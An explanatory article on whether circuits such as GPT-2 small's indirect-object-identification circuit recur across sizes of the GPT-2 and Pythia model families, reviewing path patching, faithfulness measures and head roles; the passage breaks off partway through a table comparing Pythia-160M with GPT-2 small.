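# What finding the same circuits across sizes of one model family shows about universality

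## The universality hypothesis and the two model families

The universality hypothesis is the claim that different neural networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers study a trained network's weights and activations to try to work out which computations produce its behaviour. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or a repeated name in a sentence. A circuit is a small subgraph of the network's components and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task.

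Some of the evidence for the universality hypothesis in language models comes from researchers who found the same circuit in several sizes of one model family. A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same data, tokenizer and architecture. The two families here are OpenAI's GPT-2 and EleutherAI's Pythia. How strongly these findings support the hypothesis depends on what "the same circuit" means and on how much the models in a family already have in common.

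### What the hypothesis claims

The usual wording of the hypothesis comes from *Zoom In*, a paper on image classifiers by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). It is the third of three claims they labelled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at one orientation, in four image networks of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also found neurons in all four that respond to fine texture on one side of a boundary and smooth texture on the other. Some of these low-level features also appeared in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, instead of the standard ImageNet pictures.

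Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and said that better evidence would involve characterising several features, then showing that those same features, rather than just correlated ones, form in many models. For example, detectors for fur and for dogs' bodies fire on many of the same pictures but are different features. To extend the claim to circuits, researchers would also need to show that the same pattern of weights connects the features in each model.

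Whether the hypothesis holds affects how researchers should spend their time. If it holds in its strongest sense, Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers fill in once and use on every model. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stop changing every year. In intermediate cases, some lessons would carry over between models and others would not.

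In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished strong and weak forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same specific features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. The paper's experiments on small networks that learn to multiply group elements favoured the weak form. They argued that if universality holds, insights from small models will transfer to the state-of-the-art models in use. If it fails, they said, researchers may still learn some general principles from small models but should focus on automated methods that work directly on large ones.

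### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and Pythia are both transformers. A fixed program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer takes in the sequence of tokens and outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next, with a higher logit meaning a higher probability.

The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. At every layer, attention heads and an MLP take this vector as input and add their outputs to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because components add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a head in a late layer can use what a head wrote many layers earlier.

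Attention heads move information between token positions. At each position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with the key vectors at that position and every earlier one. The comparisons yield weights that sum to one, and the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. Each position also has a value vector, which holds the information the head can move from there. The head sums these value vectors in proportion to the weights, transforms the sum, and writes the result into the residual stream at the query's position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time.

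GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. Researchers label a head by its layer and its index within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

### Tracing one task through GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that later work most often looks for in other models. The circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI), for example completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A model can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

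Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates and random names, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They introduced path patching to find the heads responsible. This method measures a component's effect along one route by replacing its activation with the one from an altered input. For example, it can test whether head 9.9 acts directly on the output for the prompt above.

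1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". Store all activations from both runs.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its original output, except 9.9, which gets its output from the altered prompt. The MLPs recompute as usual. With the other heads frozen, the change in 9.9 cannot spread through them.
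3. Record the state of the residual stream at the end of this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, put the recorded state in place of the normal one, and read off the logit difference.

If the logit difference falls sharply, head 9.9 was supplying information that favoured Mary, and that information did not pass through another head. Wang and colleagues ran this test on every head at the final token, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0). It rose sharply for two others (10.7 and 11.10), so those heads normally push against the right answer.

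Path patching is then used to work backwards from the three helpful heads. This time the endpoint is their queries instead of the final residual stream, which identifies the heads that influence where they attend. Another round identifies the heads that feed into those. The method therefore finds the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves.

### The published circuit

The result is a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The steps below are in the order the model computes them on the example prompt.

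1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0, with a weaker one at 0.10) attend back to the first "John" and write information about its position.
2. Induction heads (5.5 and 6.9, with weaker ones at 5.8 and 5.9) arrive at the same information by a longer route. Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) have already recorded, at the word "and", that "John" came just before it. At the second "John" the induction heads match this record and attend to "and". In ordinary text such heads help to continue a repeated sequence. Here their output serves as a pointer to the first "John".
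3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for the subject, John) attend to the second "John", collect these signals, and change the queries of the heads in the next step so that they attend less to "John".
4. Name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), also at the final "to", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output, which raises the logit of "Mary".
5. Negative name-mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend in the same manner but write in the opposite direction and lower that logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging spares the model large losses when it is wrong.

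The other eight heads are backup name movers. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

Several checks support the labels. For a name mover, the name at the attended position is among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues also split the output of the S-inhibition heads into a position signal (where the first "John" is) and a token signal (that the name is "John"). They replaced this output with outputs from sentences where one or both signals were inverted or scrambled. The resulting logit difference was close to 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the token signal, where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when inverted, so the position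 signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal.

A prediction about the whole procedure was also correct. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, a second "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues put a short sentence about Mary's day between the trip to the store and John's gift, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An additional "John" in the same place did not increase the error rate.

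### Faithfulness and its limits

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's task performance remains when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. Wang and colleagues corrupted a head by replacing its output with the head's average output over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names. The average keeps information that is the same across these sentences, such as the fact that a name appears in a certain position, but removes information about which name it is and whether it occurs twice. Setting outputs to zero would be simpler, but they found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value.

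With all other heads corrupted in this way, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. This high score does not uniquely identify these 26 heads. A reduced circuit of 13 heads, without the backup, negative and weaker heads, scored better, coming within 0.1 of the full model. Including negative heads lowers the score, even though the model uses them.

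For this reason Wang and colleagues added a completeness test, which disables the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and compares the effect that remains in each. Random sets of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. The description of the circuit therefore omits something that the model can use when those heads are disabled.

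The description of the IOI circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP other than the first did little damage, but disabling all the MLPs after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. When researchers report the IOI circuit in another model, they are therefore comparing only attention heads, and two models whose heads all match could still differ in what their MLPs contribute.

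### Five levels at which two models can be the same

Researchers who say that two models share a circuit may mean rather different things. From the most specific to the most general, two models can agree in:

- head position, when the head that does a job has the same layer and index in both, or at least the same relative depth;
- connections, when the same kinds of head feed one another by the same routes, as S-inhibition heads feed the queries of name movers;
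- head role, when both contain heads with the same function, such as copying a name, whatever their position and whatever feeds them;
- algorithm, when both go through the same steps, possibly with different kinds of head;
- general principle, when they have only a broad strategy in common, such as picking the answer from the prompt by raising some candidates and lowering others.

GPT-2 small shows how two models can match at one level and differ at the next. It marks the repeated "John" with both duplicate-token heads and induction heads. A second model that used only duplicate-token heads, with the rest of the circuit unchanged, would run the same algorithm, because it would still detect the repetition, suppress the repeated name and copy the other one. It would differ in head roles, because it would solve the task without induction heads or previous-token heads. A third model, with 24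 layers, could have every role and connection of GPT-2 small but differ in position, with its name movers in layer 20.

Position is the least promising level because, as Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the index of a head within its layer is arbitrary. The heads of a layer add their outputs together, so exchanging two of them changes the labels but not the model's behaviour. Comparing models of different sizes is harder still. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters has 144 heads and the one with 410 million has 384, with no predefined matching between them. Structural overlap, the share of components or connections that two circuits have in common, requires such a matching. Researchers can compute it readily for two versions of one model, but for two sizes they must first decide which heads correspond.

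Trott asks what could justify extending a claim about one model to another, and lists five axes along which components might correspond. Three match levels described above: position, relations to other components, and function. The other two are development (whether the components appear at the same point in training) and configuration (whether they occupy a particular region in the space of weights or activations). He treats function as the minimal standard, since nobody would call two circuits the same if they did different jobs. Agreement along the other axes is not necessary, but he thinks it can strengthen the case. Induction heads correspond well across models on four of these axes. Heads that fit the functional definition appear in models of various sizes, develop similarly during training, work with previous-token heads, and tend to sit at similar relative depths.

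Trott's own measurements show that training runs can agree on one axis and differ on another. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in repeated training runs of four small Pythia models. These heads formed at nearly the same time in every run, after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. But their location varied, and in the 14-million-parameter model they tended to emerge in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Trott notes that he identified the heads by their attention patterns and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions, so even their shared role is only presumed.

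On this scale, strong universality requires agreement in roles and connections, because it is the claim that models share the same specific circuits. Agreement only in algorithm or general principle supports the weak form. Chughtai and colleagues interpret their own networks this way, since all of them used one algorithm with different components. Nobody claims that head indices are universal, so a mismatch in them doesn't count against either form.

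### What the sizes of each family share

OpenAI and EleutherAI built their families for different purposes. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained four GPT-2 models to see how performance on language tasks grows with size. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, designed theirs for scientific research and kept whatever they could the same across sizes, even where they expected a choice to hurt the smaller models. The table gives the depth and width of each model in order of size.

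| | GPT-2 (124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B) | Pythia (70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Same for all: WebText, about 8 million documents, 40 GB | Same for all: the Pile, about 300 billion tokens seen in training |
| Data order | Not documented | Same for all |
| Tokenizer | Same for all: byte-level, 50,257 tokens | Same for all: trained on the Pile |
| Position encoding | Same for all: position vectors added to the token vectors at the input | Same for all: rotary, applied inside the attention heads |
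| Depth (layers) | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 6, 12, 24, 16, 24, 32, 32, 36 |
| Width (numbers per vector) | 768, 1024, 1280, 1600 | 512, 768, 1024, 2048, 2048, 2560, 4096, 5120 |
| Learning rate | Tuned by hand for each size | Set for each size, from 0.001 at 70M down to 0.00012 at 12B |
| Training runs per size | One | Ten at 70M, 160M and 410M; one at each larger size |

Some papers list the two smallest GPT-2 models as 117M and 345M. These are the same models under OpenAI's original parameter counts, which OpenAI later said were wrong.

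The GPT-2 models share a narrower training set than the Pythia models do. GPT-2 was trained on WebText, for which Radford and colleagues collected pages linked on Reddit, kept only links with at least three net upvotes, and removed Wikipedia. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a curated collection of English-language datasets. Every Pythia model saw the data in the same order, so after any given number of steps a 70M model and a 12B model had trained on the same text. Biderman and colleagues do not credit GPT-2 with either a known or a consistent training order. Models within each family also share a tokenizer, so a list of one-token names, which the IOI test needs, can be used for every size in the family.

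How a model encodes position affects how it can implement the IOI circuit. In GPT-2, the residual stream contains a position vector from the start, and Wang and colleagues suspected, without checking, that duplicate-token heads copy position information from it. Pythia uses rotary encoding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. It instead rotates part of each query and key, so that their comparison depends on the distance between the two tokens. If a Pythia model solves IOI with a position signal, it has to construct that signal another way. The two families could then use the same algorithm even though their duplicate-token heads have different internal mechanisms.

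Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, is another such case. Wang and colleagues guessed that it explains why GPT-2 small has backup name movers, because dropout favors models that still work when a part fails. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia without dropout, so backup heads in Pythia would be evidence that they can form without it.

Models within a family differ mainly in scale, but in Pythia scale does not increase evenly. The 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model (16 against 24) and half as many heads per layer, but its vectors are twice as wide. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers with 16 heads each and differ in width, so they are the better pair for comparing relative depth. The total number of heads grows from 48 in the smallest model to 1,440 in the largest.

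The number of runs per size matters because each run starts from random initial weights. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices, and comparing two runs with different seeds is the simplest way to see how much of a circuit is due to chance. Biderman and colleagues at first trained each size once on the Pile and once on a version of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. They judged repeated runs too expensive, estimating that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars in computing. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs, bringing five of the small sizes to ten seeds each. Those runs differ in data order as well as initial weights, so a comparison between them reflects both.

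The larger Pythia models have no such set. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) still lists only one seed at 12B. It also uses versions of GPT-2 small and medium trained on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText, but these don't belong to OpenAI's family because their training data differ slightly. With one run per size, a circuit may look different at 1.4B and 2.8B because of size or because of chance in a single run, and we cannot determine which by comparing the two models.

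## The name-completion circuit in four sizes of GPT-2

After analysing GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium. They again found that only a small set of heads acts directly on the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names in the sentence, which suggested to them that the heads behave in more complex ways than the name movers in GPT-2 small. They reported nothing about the earlier stages of the circuit in GPT-2 medium.

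Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced those stages in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They mainly wanted to know whether a model reuses the parts of one circuit for a different task. GPT-2 small did poorly on their second task, so they switched to GPT-2 medium and first had to reproduce the IOI circuit there. That preparatory step is the best evidence that the circuit recurs in a larger GPT-2.

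### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Merullo and colleagues used 1,000 sentences, such as one in which Matthew and Robert have fun at school and Robert then gives a ring to someone. GPT-2 medium always gave the right name, here Matthew, a higher logit than the other name. Like Wang and colleagues, Merullo's team applied path patching from the output backward and traced only attention heads.

| Role | GPT-2 small (12 layers) | GPT-2 medium (24 layers) |
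|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5.5, 6.9 and two weaker ones | 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and others |
| Inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 12.3, 13.4, 13.13 (13.14 in some passages) |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 14.14, 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5, 19.15 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | 19.1 |

The stages come in the same order in both models, but somewhat earlier in GPT-2 medium relative to its depth. Its inhibition heads start at layer 12 and its name movers at layer 14. If the circuit had stretched evenly over twice the number of layers, they would start at layers 14 and 18.

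Merullo and colleagues conclude that all the components of the original circuit are active in GPT-2 medium, with minor differences. Their patching results support this for the roles in the table and the connections between them. They do not report disabling the name movers to look for backups, and they give no faithfulness score, so we don't know how much of GPT-2 medium's performance these heads account for.

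The difference between head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium and the negative name movers in GPT-2 small is more than "minor". The negative name movers lower the logit of the right answer, but head 19.1 attends to the second mention of the subject (Robert) and lowers the logit of that name, which helps the model answer correctly. Patching head 19.1 reduced the logit difference more than patching any other head did. Its queries also depend on a mostly different set of heads (16.0, 18.2 and 18.9) from the ones that steer the name movers.

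GPT-2 medium thus has two routes to the answer. In the first, the inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, as in GPT-2 small, and these heads have the same roles and connections in both models. In the second, head 19.1 subtracts the subject from the output directly, which nothing in the published circuit of GPT-2 small does. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the separation may be a result of scale, but with one training run per size, it could also be chance.

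### A second task in the same model

In the second task, Colored Objects, the model has to name the colour of one item in a list. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then end with a question about the pencil's colour. One solved example comes before each question. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice.

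Merullo and colleagues traced the circuit for this task with the same method:

1. At the second "pencil", duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the word has occurred before.
2. At the last token, content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend to the question and pass on which object it is about.
3. Mover heads, mainly 15.14 and 16.15, attend to the listed colours and copy one to the output.

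To check the second step, they blocked the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to chance. Blocking randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

The main difference from IOI is that in Colored Objects the model uses the repetition to direct the mover heads toward a particular object's colour, rather than away from a name. Even so, when Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage, 25 of the 32 heads found in either circuit belonged to both, a Jaccard similarity of 78%. Of the other seven, four belong only to IOI (the inhibition heads and head 19.1) and three only to Colored Objects (the content gatherers).

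Merullo and colleagues warn that researchers have no well-defined criterion for which heads belong to a circuit, so the 78% overlap is approximate. For comparison, they traced two less similar tasks in GPT-2 medium. IOI shares 3 of the 18 components in the circuit for comparing years (17%) and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming a country's capital (25%). These percentages ignore components that only IOI uses, so a Jaccard similarity would be lower. The 78% overlap is clearly more than any two tasks would share by default.

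### Repairing the second circuit

The inhibition heads are also active in Colored Objects, but they spread their attention over all the listed colours and the answer to the solved example. This doesn't help the model, and patching the heads even improved the logit difference by 1 to 3%. Merullo and colleagues predicted from the IOI circuit that these heads would help if they attended to the right places. To test this, they forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to attend equally to the two wrong colours.

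Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because Merullo and colleagues used the right answer to decide where the heads they changed should attend, and head 19.1 lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The effect on the mover heads, which they left alone, is more informative. These heads attended 8.7% less to the wrong colours on average and 2.7% more to the right one, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. We would expect this from the IOI circuit, where inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend.

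A connection that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small therefore predicted how an intervention would affect a model almost three times as large, on a different task. This is better evidence that the connection recurs than a resemblance between two diagrams would be. However, Merullo and colleagues do not report a control in which they force the attention of other heads from the same layers, so some of the effect may not be specific to inhibition heads.

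### GPT-2 Large and XL

For the two largest models, Merullo and colleagues patched heads only to the output, in what they call a preliminary analysis. They listed the ten heads with the largest effect on each task. Five heads are on both lists in GPT-2 Large, and none are in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that a larger model has more paths through it, so two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads.

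The roles changed less. All five shared heads in GPT-2 Large are mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, four of the top ten IOI heads are mover heads on both tasks (35.17, 36.17, 38.12 and 39.4), and another (39.9) is a negative mover on both. Merullo and colleagues conclude that most of the important heads in both models are mover heads, although the mover heads they name make up only half of each IOI list.

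The 78% for GPT-2 medium covers every stage of the circuit, while the five in ten and zero for the larger models cover only the last stage, so the three figures should not be read as one declining series. A top-ten list is also a stricter cut-off in a larger model, since ten heads are 1.4% of the 720 in GPT-2 Large and 0.8% of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. If copying is spread over more heads as models grow, two tasks could share most of their mover heads and still differ in which ten rank highest. The results for GPT-2 XL fit this explanation, because five of its top IOI heads did the same job on Colored Objects without ranking in the top ten for that task.

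### What the overlap can show about recurrence

All these overlap figures compare two tasks inside one model, while the universality hypothesis is about one task across different models. If every size of GPT-2 had the same IOI circuit but used separate heads for Colored Objects, the overlap would be zero in each model even though the IOI circuit recurred at every size. If every size used one set of heads for both tasks, but with a different algorithm at each size, the overlap would be complete even though the circuit did not recur. So neither the 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium nor the lack of shared heads in GPT-2 XL is evidence for or against universality.

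The IOI results alone are evidence that the role of heads at the last step of the circuit recurs across sizes. In all four sizes, some of the heads with the most effect on the output copy a name, and these name movers are always in the second half of the model. They are in layers 9–10 of 12 in GPT-2 Small and 14–19 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium. The ones that Merullo and colleagues name are in layers 21–27 of 36 in GPT-2 Large and 35–39 of 48 in GPT-2 XL.

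But mover heads are not specific to IOI. In GPT-2 medium they also copy colours, and four of the seven heads that output a country's capital are movers from the other two circuits. A model that solved IOI by a different algorithm would probably still have heads like these. The most distinctive part of the IOI circuit detects the repeated name and then steers the movers away from it. Merullo and colleagues did not trace this part in GPT-2 Large or XL, so it could differ between those models and the smaller ones.

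### Greater-than and syllogisms

The greater-than task could also be used to compare sizes, this time with MLPs included. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32. They found that heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the last token and that the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of later years. With everything outside this circuit corrupted, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. They did not study any larger model.

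Merullo and colleagues traced the same task in GPT-2 medium, using 200 prompts generated with the original code. Again, attention heads fetch the last two digits of the start year and late MLPs do most of the comparison. The last MLPs in the circuit are in layers 17 to 23 of 24, compared with layers 8 to 11 of 12 in GPT-2 small, so both groups are in roughly the last third of the model. The two sizes appear to share an algorithm and a division of work between heads and MLPs. Merullo and colleagues give no faithfulness score for this circuit either. Unlike Hanna and colleagues, they do not show which years each MLP favours, so the finer detail of the comparison could differ between the two sizes.

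Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, tested all four sizes on syllogisms. The models had to complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C". In GPT-2 medium, they found heads that copy C and heads that suppress B, the term that links the two premises. Some of these heads also belong to the IOI circuit. Heads 14.14 and 15.14 copy the right answer, and 19.1 again suppresses a repeated item that would be a wrong answer. Because this finding comes from a separate analysis of a different task, it supports the role that Merullo and colleagues gave 19.1.

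Kim and colleagues found similar patterns of suppression and information flow when they patched GPT-2 small, large and XL, though individual heads contributed in more complex ways as the models grew. One pattern was reversed in GPT-2 small, which they attribute to the model's low accuracy on the task. They describe where in the sentence patching has an effect in these three sizes, but they do not build and test a separate circuit for each, so the agreement is closer to a shared algorithm than to shared roles and connections.

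DistilGPT-2 is a smaller, six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small's outputs. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, found that it fails at IOI, with 35.2% accuracy compared with 94.8% for GPT-2 small, and found no head that acts as a name mover. On greater-than, it keeps 87.7% of GPT-2 small's performance, and its head 4.1 has nearly the same attention pattern as GPT-2 small's head 9.1, with a mean correlation of 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka interpret this as the mechanism moving to an earlier layer during training. But DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2 small, so head 4.1 may just be an inherited version of 9.1. OpenAI's four sizes do not inherit weights from one another, so inheritance cannot explain why they agree.

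### How much of the family researchers have traced

The table shows what these papers did at each size.

| Model | Attention heads | IOI | Greater-than | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | Full circuit, 87% faithfulness | Full circuit, 89.5% faithfulness | Patching patterns only |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | Main stages, no faithfulness score | Circuit of 18 components, no faithfulness score | Full circuit, tested by ablation |
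| GPT-2 Large | 720 | Heads patched to the output only | None | Patching patterns only |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | Heads patched to the output only | None | Patching patterns only |

The evidence that the IOI circuit's roles and connections recur therefore comes from two models, and the original authors measured faithfulness in only one of them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, describes IOI as the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. Its own IOI check nevertheless uses GPT-2 small, because Wang and colleagues established the circuit there and because it is the only size at which all six of the toolkit's algorithms run comfortably.

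## Four tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

Researchers have traced the connections of the IOI circuit in only two sizes of GPT-2, and only at the end of training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits on four tasks in five sizes of Pythia, repeatedly throughout training. They mainly asked whether a circuit found at the end of training also describes the model at other times, since many deployed models continue to train. Using several sizes also let them check whether circuits recur as models grow.

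### The four tasks

| Task | Prompt | Expected continuation | Altered prompt | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | "Mary" replaces "Paul" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | The war starts in 1701 | 200 |
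| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | "key" replaces "keys" | 200 |

Tigges and colleagues measured performance on the first two tasks by the logit difference between the two candidate words. They used probabilities for the other two tasks because those have several right and wrong continuations. On greater-than, for example, the score is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32.

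Tigges and colleagues tested seven sizes on these tasks, all except 1B. Every model but the smallest performed about equally well by the end of training. This makes the sizes easier to compare, because a difference between two circuits is unlikely to come from one model being much better at the task. But it also means that larger models have little to gain from a different algorithm. Tigges and colleagues consider it very possible that the trends would be different on harder tasks, which small models cannot solve and which allow a wider range of algorithms.

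### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each Pythia model's weights during training, called checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 training steps. The rest are 1,000 steps (about 2.1 billion tokens) apart, ending at 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues treated attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges, then searched for a circuit in three stages.

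1. They estimated how much the loss would change if an edge carried the activation from the altered prompt instead of the original one. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the loss at the receiving component. It averages that gradient over several inputs that lie between the original and the altered prompt.
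2. They ranked the edges by the absolute size of this estimate and built circuits from the top of the list.
3. They ran each candidate circuit with every edge outside it corrupted, and looked for the smallest one that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. The candidates ranged from a single edge to 5% of the model's edges.

Corrupting each edge in turn would be more accurate, but the number of runs would grow with the size of the model. EAP-IG needs a fixed number of passes, which matters because covering five models, four tasks and 154 checkpoints takes about 3,000 searches.

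The 80% threshold is not comparable with the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small, because Wang's team replaced outputs with averages, while the Pythia tests gave the corrupted edges activations from a prompt where the right answer is "John". Tigges and colleagues also did not run Wang's completeness test, which they describe as complex and demanding. Their circuits may therefore omit components that the model uses, and a different subgraph of the same model might also pass the 80% test.

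The circuit search excluded the 6.9B and 12B models to save compute. The largest model in which it found circuits has 2.8 billion parameters and 1,024 attention heads.

### When the head roles appear

Tigges and colleagues followed four types of attention head through training. Two of them, induction heads and name movers, were already known from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. Successor heads raise the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11", which helps with the greater-than task. Copy suppression heads attend to an earlier word whose logit is already high and lower that logit.

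Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and could do the greater-than task immediately afterward. Successor heads formed at about the same time. Name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models improved on IOI. Copy suppression heads formed over a similar period, but their speed of formation and strength varied between models.

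The sizes develop these roles close together, since 8 billion tokens is less than 3% of the training run. But 8 billion is also four times 2 billion, and the roughly four checkpoints in that range are too few to show whether the roles appear in exactly the same order at every size.

Larger models did not consistently learn faster. On IOI, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the same pace as the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that how quickly the necessary heads can form may limit how fast any model learns the task.

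The timing may be shared because every Pythia model had been trained on the same text by any given step. Tigges and colleagues point to the quantization model of neural scaling, a theory that models learn skills in order of how often the training data require them. If this explains the timing, the sizes agree because they share training data, and a family trained on other data could follow a different schedule. The timing of induction heads may be more general, since Olsson and colleagues had earlier found them emerging at 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of various sizes.

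### Heads change roles during training

In the 160M model, Tigges and colleagues tracked up to five of the strongest heads for each role. The heads that filled a role changed, even after the model had learned the task:

- Head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion.
- Head 5.9 was the main successor head for most of training but lost this behaviour near the end.
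- Head 11.0 became a stronger successor head just as 5.9 weakened.

The model's performance remained stable throughout. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which some components compensate for the loss of others, may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

The main successor role moves from head 5.9, in the middle of a 12-layer model, to head 11.0, in its last layer. If this can happen within one model without making it worse at the task, we shouldn't expect a role to stay at the same relative depth across two model sizes. This is another reason to give little weight to head position when comparing circuits.

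The history of head 4.6 is harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues identified name movers using the copy score, Wang's check of how often the attended name is among the five highest-scoring tokens. Induction heads can also copy the token they attend to, so this score alone does not distinguish them from name movers. The diagram of the final IOI circuit lists 4.6 as an induction head.

They also measured how much whole circuits changed during training, using the Jaccard similarity between a circuit's nodes at one checkpoint and at earlier checkpoints. Circuits generally fluctuated more in the 70M and 160M models than in the larger ones. The gendered-pronoun circuits changed considerably even late in training. These figures compare each model only with itself, so they do not measure how much structure models of different sizes share.

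### Larger models have larger circuits

Larger models needed more nodes, on average across checkpoints, to reach the 80% threshold. Tigges and colleagues report that model size and circuit size had a correlation of 0.72 for IOI, 0.72 for subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for greater-than and 0.6 for gendered pronouns.

Each correlation comes from only five models, so it has to be at least 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the one for greater-than is. The correlation has the same direction for all four tasks, but its strength is very uncertain. Circuit size also varied a lot during training, with no clear pattern by model or task.

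Tigges and colleagues interpret the growth as more heads taking on the same roles, rather than each head becoming more specialised. This would fit the results for GPT-2 XL, where copying may be spread over more heads than in the smaller models. However, counting nodes doesn't show whether a circuit has more heads of familiar kinds or additional kinds of heads. Researchers can only tell by examining what the heads do, which Tigges and colleagues did in detail only for IOI.

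### The IOI circuit in Pythia-160M

Tigges and colleagues used path patching to work backward from the output of the fully trained 160M model, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so their depths are directly comparable.

| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.6 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 3.0 and a weaker one | None |
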